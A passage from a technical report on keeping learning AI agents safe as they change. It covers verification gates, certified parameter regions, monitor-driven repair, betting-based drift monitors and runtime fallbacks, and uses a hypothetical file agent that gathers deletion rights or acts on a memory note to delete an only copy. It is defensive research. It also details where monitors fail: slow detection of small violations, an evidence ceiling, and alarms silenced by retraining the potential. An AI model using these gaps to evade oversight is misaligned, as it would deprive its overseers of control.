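Developers can keep their existing training method and check each new version of the agent before deploying it. They deploy the new version only if they can show that it satisfies the drift condition. Otherwise, they keep using the old one.

A gate can justify a much lower limit on risk because the potential has to hold only for the versions it accepts, not for every permitted policy. The earlier filter that missed one in 10,000 attempts to delete the archive had a worst-case potential of 63% over 10,000 steps, assuming an attempt on every step. Suppose the gate accepts only versions that attempt a deletion with probability at most 1 in 1,000 on any step, whatever has happened before. The risk is then at most one in ten million per step and at most 0.1% over 10,000 steps. But it is hard to show that a neural network stays within this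 limit on attempts in every situation that could arise, including those that never came up in testing.

### Enlarging a verified region

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that starts with a controller that is safe only near its target. As the method learns how the system responds, it enlarges the region in which safety can be proved, while the potential Φ stays the same. This region contains every state where Φ is below a level chosen so that Φ provably falls on every step from inside the region. A run that starts in the region therefore never leaves it.

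The method predicts the next value of Φ using a rough physical model and a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the rough model's errors and gives a margin of uncertainty for every prediction. Suppose Φ is 4 in some state and the prediction for the next step is 3, give or take 2. The true value could be 5, which is higher than the current value, so the state fails the test. If nearby measurements reduce the margin to 0.5, the next value is at most 3.5 and the state passes. Because a continuous space has too many points to test, the method tests a grid and requires a slightly larger fall in Φ, which covers the points in between.

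Each round of learning has four steps:

1. Adjust the policy to perform better, with a penalty wherever Φ might rise.
2. Find the highest level below which Φ falls on every step, even if the predictions are off by the full margin.
3. Among the actions that cannot take the system out of this region, try the one with the most uncertain outcome.
4. Add the result to the model.

If a new policy has a smaller verified region than the old one, the developers can go back to the old policy, which is still safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every verified region in the sequence is safe. The risk δ covers all the updates together, so it does not build up as the agent keeps learning.

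The method was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright with a motor too weak to recover from large tilts. The initial model had the wrong mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the verified region had grown, a small neural network controlled the pendulum much better than the initial policy, and the pendulum had never fallen. However, the theory requires such wide margins that the experiment used narrower ones, which hold for each state separately but not for all states at once, so the theory only partly guarantees this result.

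The method would be hard to apply to the file agent. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum described by its angle and speed needs 10,000 points, but a system with ten variables needs 10²⁰. The proof also assumes that similar actions have similar effects, but in a file system a command that differs by one character can delete a different folder. For the same kind of physical system, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a controller that plans several steps ahead and requires that a safe action will still exist at the end of every plan. They tested it on a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole.

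### Spending the margin of a safe policy

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, objected that earlier researchers had designed their Lyapunov functions by hand, with no general principle to guide them. Their own method constructs the function from a *baseline policy* that already keeps the expected total harm in a task below a set limit. An updated policy must then satisfy, in every state x,

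E[Φ(x′) + c | x] ≤ Φ(x),

where x′ is the next state. This is the harm condition with zero slack, so by the telescoping argument the expected total harm is at most the potential's starting value.

The simplest choice for Φ(x) is the harm that the baseline policy would be expected to do from x onwards. The two sides are then exactly equal under the baseline, which leaves a new policy no room for extra risk in any state. Chow and colleagues create room by adding the unused part of the limit to the potential. Suppose the baseline's expected harm is 0.02 in a task of 100 steps and the company allows 0.05. The remaining 0.03 provides an allowance of 0.0003 per step, and the potential becomes

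Φ(x) = expected future harm under the baseline + 0.0003 × expected number of steps left.

The potential starts at 0.05, the company's limit. Under the baseline, the left-hand side is now 0.0003 below the right-hand side at every step, and an updated policy may use that difference to work faster. Since the updated policy also meets the limit of 0.05, it can serve as the baseline for the next update. But the potential changes with the baseline, so developers who change the baseline in the middle of a task have to account for the jump in the potential.

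This allows more updates than requiring a single potential to be valid for every permitted policy. Chow and colleagues describe an earlier method, which computes a supermartingale valid for all policies, as safe but conservative. Their own constraints can also rule out the best policy, but they prove that this does not happen if the baseline is close enough to that policy. To check this condition, developers would need to know how far the baseline is from a policy they have not found yet.

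Chow and colleagues report that their algorithms balanced performance and safety significantly better than existing ones on a set of planning tasks. In large problems, though, developers have to use a learned approximation of the potential, and the inequality is then only as reliable as that approximation. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* makes the related criticism that this family of algorithms performs well but includes no way to check whether the resulting policies are correct.

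Much of the later work also concerns one task at a time. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, date most of the field to 2017 or later. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, point out that methods for safe training on a single task do not address later adaptation of the policy to a new one. They discuss an alternative, SPoRt (Cloete, Vertovec and Margellos, 2025), which limits how much more likely any action may become relative to a base policy. SPoRt's upper limit on risk grows with the length of the task until the limit is too high to be useful.

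Small changes to a policy can compound over many steps. If each action is at most 1% more likely than before, a particular run of 100 steps may be up to 2.7 times as likely, and a run of 1,000 steps up to about 21,000 times as likely. If the old policy had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in 1,000 steps, this calculation shows only that the new policy's chance is at most about 2%. After about 1,400 steps the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the new policy's risk, even if the old policy's risk is still one in a million.

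### A safe box around the parameters

SafeAdapt, a method by Anisimov and colleagues, certifies a region of parameters before the new training starts. Any training method can then search this region, and developers don't have to verify each version separately.

Engineers first label as unsafe every action that could lead to an unsafe state on the next step. They need to know which outcomes are possible, but not their probabilities. A program then compiles the *demonstration data*, a list of every state that has at least one unsafe action, together with the safe actions available there. The aim is to find a region around the current parameters in which every policy prefers a safe action in every listed state.

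The region is a box, so each parameter has its own permitted range. To check a box, the method passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 applied to an input of 2 gives an output between 1.8 and 2.2. This produces a guaranteed minimum for the total probability that any network with parameters in the box assigns to the safe actions. An optimiser widens the box as far as it can while keeping this minimum high enough.

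The total probability of the safe actions is high enough when it exceeds M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With two safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 2/3. If the safe actions together have more than 2/3 of the probability, one of them has more than 1/3 and the unsafe action has less, so the agent's first choice is safe. Below the threshold, the total can rise even as the agent's first choice becomes unsafe. In an example from Anisimov and colleagues, the safe actions have probabilities of 45% and 15% and the unsafe action has 40%, so the agent chooses safely. If the safe probabilities change to 38% and 23%, their total rises from 60% to 61%, but the agent now prefers the unsafe action, which has 39%.

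Training on the new task then proceeds as usual, except that after each update the method moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest edge. Every intermediate version stays in the box, so safety doesn't depend on the number of updates. The developers could also draw a new box around the latest version and check it against the same list, which would let the agent move further from its original parameters.

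SafeAdapt's guarantee implies a drift condition, although the method does not use a potential. Let Φ be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. A certified version never takes an action that could lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, so Φ stays at 0. Engineers could certify a more informative potential by labeling an action unsafe whenever it would raise Φ by more than b on average. The rest of the method would stay the same, but they would have to know these averages.

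Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a lake without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. After the agent had learned one layout, they trained it on another with the holes or apples in different places and checked whether it was still safe on the first. They compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained training and with *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), a regularisation method that penalises changes to parameters important for the old task.

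| Environment and method | Old layout: listed states with a safe choice | Old layout: safe runs | New layout: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4×4, unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 8×8, unconstrained | 49% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 8×8, EWC | 79% | 12% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 8×8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
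| Poisoned Apple 5×5, unconstrained | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5, EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

The EWC penalty helped on Frozen Lake but did not prevent forgetting, because a strong enough reward can outweigh it. A hard limit on the parameters prevents this by construction. The experiments include only one regularisation method, at one strength, so they do not show how well the best such method could do.

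The results also show that a safe run can reveal little about a policy. On the smaller lake, the unconstrained agent chose badly in only 12% of the listed states, yet it fell into a hole in 90% of runs because its usual path went through those states. In Poisoned Apple, it chose badly in 7% of the listed states but never did harm, because its path avoided them. Watching only its runs on the old layout would have revealed no fault, but a different starting position might have.

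SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the listed states of the old task, and it holds only if the agent always takes its most probable action. It does not cover holes in new places. It also does not ensure that the box contains a policy that does well on the new task, and the lower reward on the larger lake suggests that it may not always contain one. The ranges widen with every layer, so the certified box may become very small for a deep network.

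For the file agent, the main obstacle would be listing the states. A few predicates, such as whether the agent has write access, can summarise its situation well enough for a filter, as in Baheri and Wei's sandbox. But the agent's network reads the full text of requests and files, and two texts with the same predicates can lead to different actions. To get the same guarantee, the developers would need to list every text the agent might read.

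### Repairing the policy and the potential together

When the equations of motion are unknown and there are too many states to list, developers can run the system, look for violations and retrain. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* does this with two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the potential. In this report's notation, the potential must be at most L wherever the system may start and above L in every unsafe state. While the potential is below L, its rate of increase may not exceed its remaining distance to L, so it can approach L but not cross it.

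The researchers built two monitors. The certificate monitor raises an alarm when the system is unsafe or the potential breaks one of its conditions. The predictive monitor estimates how soon such a violation could happen if the system accelerated towards it as fast as physically possible, and compares the estimate with a preset threshold. Both monitors save the states that trigger alarms, and the developers retrain both networks on them, with a penalty for each broken condition.

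The main test used a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Its original policy and potential came from SABLAS, an existing learning method. The researchers monitored 1,000 flights, retrained the networks and tested them on 50 more flights. They also tried a simpler repair that used only unsafe states as new training data.

| Version | Time outside the unsafe set | Time with the potential at or below L | Time the limit on its rise held |
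|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Simple repair | 96.61% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Certificate monitor | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| Predictive monitor, best setting for the limit on its rise | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

Monitoring the potential cut the drone's unsafe time from about 7 seconds to 1 per flight, with each monitored flight lasting about 120 seconds. The improvement is real because the unsafe set stayed the same throughout. But one unsafe second per flight is still a lot for a drone, and the researchers say their method does not guarantee a correct policy. They recommend it for policies that already stay safe at least 90% of the time.

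The other two columns are harder to interpret because the repair also changed the potential that defines them. These scores should rise if the policy gets safer, but they can also rise because the same behaviour counts as less dangerous under the new potential.

The drone results suggest that some of this happened. After repair with the certificate monitor, the drone spent 0.87% of the time in unsafe states, where the potential should have been above L, yet the potential was at or below L 100.00% of the time. If both figures come from the same flights, the repaired potential was at a safe level in almost every unsafe moment. Before repair, the potential was above L 13% of the time, about twice as long as the drone was unsafe. The 100.00% figure therefore does not show that the repaired potential was a better warning signal, and it may have been a worse one.

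The file agent's developers could make the same mistake more easily. Suppose a retrained version of the agent starts collecting deletion rights, and the rising potential sets off the monitor's alarms. If the developers then retrain the potential to remove the alarms, it may learn to score unnecessary deletion rights at 0.1 instead of 0.9. The alarms would stop and the calculated limit on risk would fall, but the agent would be as dangerous as before. In the extreme case, a potential that is 0 everywhere never rises. Only the requirement that the potential be high in unsafe states rules this out, and training can enforce it only if the data contains enough unsafe states.

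To guard against this, the developers could hold out a fixed set of unsafe examples from training and reject any new potential that scores one of them too low. They could also check the new policy against the old potential before replacing that potential. The old potential may be wrong, but any disagreement would at least show them what the repair had changed.

Repairing only one network makes changes in the scores easier to trace. In a second test, a simulated ship sailed among 32 others under a policy that was already safe almost all the time, so the researchers kept the policy fixed and repaired only the potential. After 15,000 monitored voyages and another 20,000 in a second round, the potential violated its conditions much less often. The ship behaved as before, so any change in the scores had to come from the potential.

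### Changes that leave the weights alone

An agent can also change its behaviour while its parameters stay the same. Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, do this on purpose to make an agent safer. Their agent is a transformer trained on recorded behaviour, and it can continue a sequence of states and actions in imagination. At the start of a task, the method does the following:

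1. It imagines several runs and picks the one whose most dangerous moment is least dangerous.
2. It uses a short segment of this run as a prompt and imagines more runs.
3. It picks the run in which the potential avoids rising on the most steps, and uses a segment of that run as the prompt for the real task.

Their potential measures how unfamiliar a state and action are, given the agent's training data and imagined runs. Unfamiliarity works as a measure of danger when the data comes from experts who avoided hazards, but it would be less suitable for the file agent. If administrators routinely deleted old archives, deleting one would look familiar from the logs, and therefore safe, even when it was the only copy.

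Han and colleagues tested the method on twelve simulated navigation tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. For an agent trained with information about costs, the average cost fell from 1.18 to 0.895, where 1 is the permitted limit, and its reward hardly changed. But the cost rose on three tasks, and three tasks stayed above the limit. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the chosen run is very likely to stay in the safe region if the agent's world model generates enough candidate runs. This result is about the predicted run, so it applies to the real one only if the world model is accurate.

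A gate that checks only parameters misses changes caused by a prompt, because the prompt leaves every weight unchanged, at the centre of the certified box. The developers also have no new version to test. Prompts can make an agent more dangerous. When Han and colleagues chose prompts at random, costs in half of the Safety Gymnasium tasks were often higher than with no prompt.

Suppose the file agent keeps notes between sessions, and an administrator once lets it delete a folder called "old". The agent writes down that it may delete folders with this name. A week later it reads the note and deletes another department's "old" folder, which holds the only copy of some contracts. The developers have not retrained the agent, so the gate never runs.

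The developers could in principle treat the notes and prompts as part of the state, but they would have to certify the policy for every possible combination, and a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible forms. It is more practical to gate the notes as well, so that the agent can keep only entries of a few approved types, or to erase them after each task. Requests and files would still enter the context during a task, so the developers would also need a filter on actions that applies whatever the agent has read. The drift condition also covers changes to the notes and prompts, since the history includes all of them. A monitor that tests the condition while the agent runs could therefore detect a change that a gate on the weights would miss.

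## Testing the drift condition while the agent runs

A drift monitor must gather evidence over many steps, but many familiar statistical tests need a fixed number of independent samples. A learning agent's steps are not independent, and its developers want to stop the agent as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Two papers from October 2026, one by Cao and colleagues and one by Giacobbe and colleagues, therefore use a test that works like a series of bets against the drift condition.

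### Betting on a rise

The monitor keeps a running score M, the *evidence*, which starts at 1. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Before the agent acts, the monitor sets a bet size w of 0 or more, using only what it has observed so far.
2. After the agent acts, the monitor calculates how far the potential rose beyond the slack, d = Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ − b.
3. It multiplies M by 1 + w·d.
4. It raises an alarm if M has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

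M grows when the potential rises by more than the slack and otherwise shrinks or stays the same. M must never become negative, which limits the bet. Because the potential cannot fall below 0, d is at least −(Φₜ + b), so w can be at most 1/(Φₜ + b).

In the earlier example, the file agent's potential rose from 0.3 to 0.9 with probability 0.1 under the old policy and 0.3 under the retrained one, and otherwise fell to 0.2. With no slack and a bet of 1, the rise multiplies M by 1.6 and the fall multiplies it by 0.9. The average factor is 0.97 under the old policy and 1.11 under the retrained one.

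Suppose the retrained agent keeps returning to this situation, and the monitor bets only there. Because the factors multiply, the speed of detection depends on their average logarithm, which is 0.3 × ln 1.6 + 0.7 × ln 0.9, or about 0.067. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so M typically reaches 20 after about 45 visits. The best bet, about 1.83, would reduce this to 37 visits. The largest permitted bet, 3.33, would take about 65 visits, because M shrinks too much on the ordinary steps.

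### Why false alarms stay rare

If the drift condition holds, the average of d given the history is at most 0. The average of 1 + w·d is then at most 1 for any permitted bet, so M is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

This argument only requires the condition to hold at each step, given everything that came before. The steps don't have to be independent. One accident may make the next more likely, and the developers may retrain the agent because of something it did an hour ago. The monitor can also check M after every step without increasing the 5% limit, which already covers the whole run.

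The monitor must set each bet before observing the outcome. Otherwise it could bet only on the steps where the potential had risen, and M would soon reach 20 even for a healthy agent.

Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the chance of an alarm before the first violation is at most α, so the limit also covers runs in which the condition fails later. Developers monitoring several potentials can divide α among them. For example, with five potentials at 1% each, each monitor would raise an alarm at 100 instead of 20, and the chance of any false alarm would still be at most 5%.

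### A ceiling on the evidence

The simplest monitor uses the same bet on every step. When there is no slack, this bet can be at most 1/B for the monitor to be valid at every value of the potential. But with a bounded potential, a monitor that keeps to this limit can never raise an alarm at α = 0.05.

To see why, note that 1 + x is never more than eˣ. The product of all the factors is therefore at most e raised to the sum of all the terms w·d. Without slack, the rises telescope to the difference between the last potential and the first:

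M ≤ e^(w(Φ_T − Φ₀)) ≤ e^(wB) ≤ e ≈ 2.72.

The evidence M never exceeds 2.72, no matter how long the run lasts or how badly the agent behaves. Slack lowers M further. Averaging the scores of several fixed bets does not help, because each score stays below 2.72. The developers could lower the alarm threshold to 2.72, but the guarantee would then allow false alarms in up to 37% of runs.

The ceiling exists because a bounded potential cannot keep rising. The agent may violate the condition repeatedly in one situation, but the potential must fall in another. A bet of the same size on every step loses its earlier gains when the potential falls.

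Bets can be larger when the potential is low. Without slack, the largest permitted bet is 1/Φₜ, which makes each factor equal to Φₜ₊₁/Φₜ. Cao and colleagues show that M is then Φₜ/Φ₀, the current potential divided by its starting value, so the monitor raises an alarm when the potential reaches 20 times its starting value. Since the potential cannot exceed B, an alarm is possible only if Φ₀ is at most αB. With B = 1 and α = 0.05, the file agent would have to start at 0.05 or below. If it starts at 0.1, M can never exceed 10.

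Developers can also use larger fixed bets if they know that the potential never falls far in a single step. In the hill example by Giacobbe and colleagues, the potential is the robot's distance from its target, and the robot moves only 0.01 per step. A backward slip at distance 7 can raise M by at most 0.14% if the bet is set using only the fact that distance cannot be negative, but by 75% if the step size is also used. This helps little for the file agent, because an administrator can lower the potential from 0.9 to 0.2 in one step by revoking the agent's rights. If 0.7 were the largest possible fall, the ceiling would be about 4.2.

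### Betting only when a rise is likely

The monitor can get past the ceiling by adjusting its bets based on earlier steps. Suppose the file agent collects permissions during each project and gives them up afterwards, so that its potential climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 in 40 steps of 0.01 and then falls back the same way. Each climb violates a zero-slack drift condition. A constant bet of 2 would lose during each descent about as much as it gained during the climb. A monitor that bet 2 during the climbs and nothing during the descents would multiply M by 1.02⁴⁰, or about 2.2, in each cycle and would raise an alarm on the fourth climb. If it changed its bet five steps late at every turn, it would still raise an alarm on the fifth.

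Cao and colleagues adapt the bet in this way by dividing the sum of recent rises by the sum of their squares, using 0 if the sum of rises is negative. They cap the result at 1/Φₜ or 100, whichever is smaller. Each rise loses 8% of its weight per step. Without this discount, the sum of the rises would again telescope to Φₜ − Φ₀, and a long fall early in the run could hide a later climb. In their experiments, removing the discount led to far fewer alarms on systems with faulty potentials.

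The monitors were tested on four simulated systems, with 1,000 starting points and 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each. Two systems had a valid potential. In the third, a disturbance made the potential invalid from step 100 onwards. In the fourth, a learned potential was invalid from the start. The table compares the adaptive bets with watching the potential directly, for a constant alarm threshold of 20.

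| System | Starting points with alarms in over 5% of runs: direct | Same: adaptive | Highest alarm rate from any starting point: direct | Same: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one variable | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Valid, oscillator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator with disturbance | 18.1% | 82.1% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Invalid learned potential | 24.0% | 79.0% | 69.4% | 96.3% |

Both monitors kept false alarms below 5%. Direct monitoring detected the disturbance in every run from some starting points, where the initial potential was as low as 0.001, but rarely detected it from points with higher potential. Adaptive bets detected it from most starting points.

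Cao and colleagues also averaged the scores of several fixed bets between 1 and 100, each reduced to 1/Φₜ whenever it would have been too large. On the oscillator with the disturbance, these monitors raised alarms in at most 1.2% of runs from any starting point. The ceiling of 2.72 does not strictly apply to such large bets, but they too lost evidence during the many steps before the disturbance, while the potential was falling.

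Violations may also depend on the system's state. Giacobbe and colleagues predict the next rise from past rises and choose the bet that would have made M grow fastest on them. They compare weighting past steps equally, favoring recent steps, and favoring steps that began in similar states. The second and third versions each average over several settings because nobody knows in advance how far back in time or how far from the current state to look. For each change to a system, they ran 50 simulations with α = 0.05. The table shows the median number of observations before detection in brackets where at least half the runs led to an alarm.

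| Change to the system | Observations that violate the condition | Alarms, equal weights | Alarms, recent steps | Alarms, similar states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 37.6% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
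| Linear controller loses 5% of its feedback | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller loses 20% of its feedback | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building and the tanks, the condition held on average along the run but failed in some states. Only the monitor that compared similar states could distinguish those failures from the average. Over all 18 settings with these three systems, it raised alarms in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for the monitor that weighted all steps equally and 28.2% for the one that favored recent steps. The file agent might need the same method if it misbehaves only in folders without a backup. Favoring recent steps worked better in a test with a temporary fault, so no version was best everywhere.

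Giacobbe and colleagues also tested neural-network controllers with learned potentials. When they required only that the potential not rise on average, the equal-weight monitor raised alarms in 10.7% of runs. When they required an average fall of at least 0.0005 per step, it raised alarms in 71.9% of the same runs. Much of the difference is probably because a stricter requirement is easier to violate. The evidence ceiling may also contribute, because a required fall adds a fixed amount to every d, which prevents the rises from cancelling out.

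### Adding harm to the test

Adaptive bets cannot help if the potential never changes. Suppose the file agent's potential stays at 0.1 while the agent deletes a file without authorisation on 1% of steps. The monitor has no increases to bet on, so it will never trigger an alarm.

The harm condition from the section on average harm is violated here, so the monitor can test that instead. The score for each step becomes

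d = Φₜ₊₁ + cₜ − Φₜ − b.

The changes in the potential still cancel, but the harms add up. If the agent does more harm per step than the slack allows, the sum and the evidence both grow without limit.

With Φ steady at 0.1 and b = 0.001, the largest permitted bet is about 9.9. Suppose the monitor bets 9. A harmless step multiplies M by 0.991, and a harmful one multiplies it by 9.991. If the true harm rate were 0.001, exactly what the slack allows, the average factor would be 1. At the actual rate of 0.01, the average logarithm is

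0.99 × ln 0.991 + 0.01 × ln 9.991 ≈ 0.0141.

Dividing ln 20 by this gives a typical delay of about 213 steps. The delay varies from run to run because two harms within about 180 steps trigger an alarm, but more widely spaced harms may not.

The monitor can't raise an alarm until at least two harms have occurred, because one harm can multiply M by at most about 11 and harmless steps only lower it. This is acceptable for ordinary files, but it makes the monitor useless for protecting the company's only archive. Detection is also slower when the potential is high, because the permitted bets are smaller. At a steady potential of 0.9, detecting the same harm rate would take about 470 steps.

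Another problem is that long harmless periods make the monitor less sensitive to later harms. After 1,000 harmless steps with a bet of 9, M would be down to about 0.0001, and the monitor would need at least six harms to raise an alarm. Giacobbe and colleagues avoid this by dividing the initial evidence of 1 among several accounts. The monitor bets some of it at once and holds the rest in reserve to open new accounts later. The total is still a supermartingale, because opening an account only moves evidence out of the reserve.

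In one of their schemes, the first account gets 61% of the initial evidence, the second 15% and the third 7%, and later accounts get ever smaller shares. If the monitor opens an account every 1,000 steps, the one opened at step 10,000 gets about 0.5% and has to grow about 4,000-fold. If the file agent begins to do harm at that point, detection takes about 590 steps instead of 213. The extra delay is modest, given that the monitor still works after a long quiet period.

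### What silence means

The absence of an alarm does not show that the drift condition holds. A bound on the false-alarm rate does not limit how often the monitor misses a violation, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy the bound.

Small violations are hard to tell from chance. When the linear controller in the experiments lost 5% of its feedback, it violated the condition on every step, yet each of the three monitors missed more than half the runs. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a limit on the delay for persistent violations. They first scale the scores to lie between −1 and 1. If the average score is at least ε on every step, and one account with a share ρ of the initial evidence always bets ε/2, then the chance of an alarm is at least 1 − γ within

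(8/ε²) × ln(1/(αργ)) steps.

A violation half as large can therefore take four times as long to detect. The 20% and 5% losses of feedback led to average scores of about 0.038 and 0.0096. With ρ = 1 and an even chance of detection, the formula gives about 20,000 steps for the larger loss and 320,000 for the smaller. The monitors detected the larger loss in about 1,300 to 2,300 steps, so the formula overestimates the detection time, but it shows why a fault a quarter of the size was so much harder to detect.

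The evidence also comes only from situations the agent has met, so it cannot show that a retrained agent would delete the archive if somebody gave it the rights. A particular run can still end in harm even if the monitor raises no alarm. If a valid potential starts at 0.02, up to 2% of runs can reach an unsafe state. The drift condition holds throughout those runs, so an alarm in them would be false.

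A monitor may raise an alarm when there is no danger. In Cao and colleagues' tests on the disturbed oscillator, 47% of the monitored runs triggered an alarm, but none became unsafe. The alarms were still correct because the disturbance had invalidated the potential.

### From an alarm to a stop

To test whether an alarm can prevent harm, Cao and colleagues used a simulated robot arm controlled by the pre-trained policy π0.5. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. Leaving a box-shaped workspace counted as unsafe. They trained a potential for each task on 20 normal runs and then introduced six faults, such as turning the movement commands by 90° or 180°, or pushing the arm with a constant force. An alarm stopped all movement and locked the arm's brakes.

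Of the 180 faulty runs, 83 became unsafe without the stop and 19 with it. The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. The monitor's computation took 0.43 milliseconds, under 1% of each 50-millisecond control step.

These results depend on how readily the monitor raised an alarm. The main test used a threshold that started low and rose during the run, which weakened the guarantee on false alarms. Cao and colleagues also tried a constant threshold and one that started high and fell.

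| Alarm threshold during the run | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs despite the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 137 of 180 | 19 |
| Stays at 10 | 10% | 131 of 180 | 40 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 63 of 180 | 65 |

The best safety result therefore came with a guarantee of only 27%. The paper also proves that if a threshold fixed in advance ever drops below 10, it cannot keep a 10% guarantee for every possible evidence process.

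In some runs, the fault drove the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to cross any of these thresholds. When the rising threshold triggered an alarm before the arm would have left, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. Stopping the arm did not help the robot finish its task, which it completed in 12 of the faulty runs without the stop and 10 with it. After the researchers used the recorded runs to correct the policy's commands, the robot completed the task in 101 runs, and only one run became unsafe.

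Simpler monitors can react faster. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared evidence-based monitors with a plain threshold on a safety score. The monitors had to catch wrong answers to mathematics problems and harmful replies while a language model was still writing. On the mathematics problems, the threshold flagged wrong answers about halfway through on average, while the evidence-based monitors caught more of them but much later. One of the evidence-based monitors also exceeded its false-alarm limit on one model at the strictest settings. The evidence-based monitors had to learn probability distributions from data, which may explain the failure. The bets described above do not require this.

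However, developers have to set the threshold using labelled examples from the same distribution as the agent's later behaviour, and retraining can change that distribution. A drift monitor avoids this problem, but both types of monitor depend on the quality of the number they track. Schirmer and colleagues found that detection was nearly perfect with a safety score trained for the task, but stayed below 80% with a more general score on a different data set.

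### Runtime assurance and the fallback

Engineers have long combined a monitor with a trusted fallback in a design called *runtime assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a primary controller that runs the system until a monitor detects imminent danger, when decision logic hands control to a backup controller. As with a filter, safety does not depend on the primary controller, which can be a neural network or a human pilot, so engineers can change that controller without verifying the design again.

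The monitor in this design usually checks whether the backup controller can still save the system, while a drift monitor checks whether the potential still gives a valid limit on the risk. The file agent needs both checks because evidence against the drift condition may take hundreds of steps to build up, but a dangerous rise in the potential requires immediate action.

The fallback needs a safe state to end in. A car can stop at the roadside, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback might be to circle in a safe area. Stopping the file agent abruptly halfway through moving a folder could leave some files in neither place. A better fallback would undo or finish the current operation, give up all deletion rights and wait for a person. A simple program outside the agent should carry out the fallback, so that retraining the agent cannot change it.

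The decision logic also has to determine when the agent gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a system *latched* if the fallback stays in control until a separate condition is met, such as approval by a human operator. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the immediate danger has passed. A latched fallback makes more sense after a drift alarm, because a later fall in M does not restore confidence in the potential and someone has to find out what caused the alarm. With a latched fallback and α = 0.05, developers must accept that up to 5% of healthy runs will end in an unnecessary stop.

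If a safety system intervenes unnecessarily, people may switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, a system that keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. During the system's development, one pilot said that pilots would probably turn it off after a single false recovery. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

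The designers also had to decide how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

### Allowing for delay

The monitor has to trigger the fallback before the system becomes unsafe, while the fallback can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time.

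Suppose the file agent's potential can rise by at most 0.05 per step, and the fallback needs five steps to cancel pending commands and revoke the agent's rights. The potential can rise by up to 0.25 in that time, so if the unsafe level L is 1, the fallback must start when the potential reaches 0.75. In general, if the potential can rise by at most r per step and the fallback takes k steps, the fallback must start at L − kr.

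Setting the trigger lower makes the monitor act earlier, but also more often. If the potential starts at 0.02 and the slack is zero, a healthy run has at most a 2.7% chance of reaching a trigger at 0.75, compared with at most 2% for a trigger at 1. A delay of 15 steps would require a trigger at 0.25, which up to 8% of healthy runs could reach. A delay of 20 steps would require a trigger at 0, so the agent could never run.

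The calculation fails if the potential can jump. The file agent's jump from 0.3 to 0.9 on gaining deletion rights would pass the trigger at 0.75 and leave the fallback a margin of only 0.1, enough for two steps instead of five. The developers could solve this by making new deletion rights take effect only after five steps. The potential could then rise gradually during the wait, and the fallback could cancel the rights before the agent could use them.

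## When the agent influences what the monitor observes

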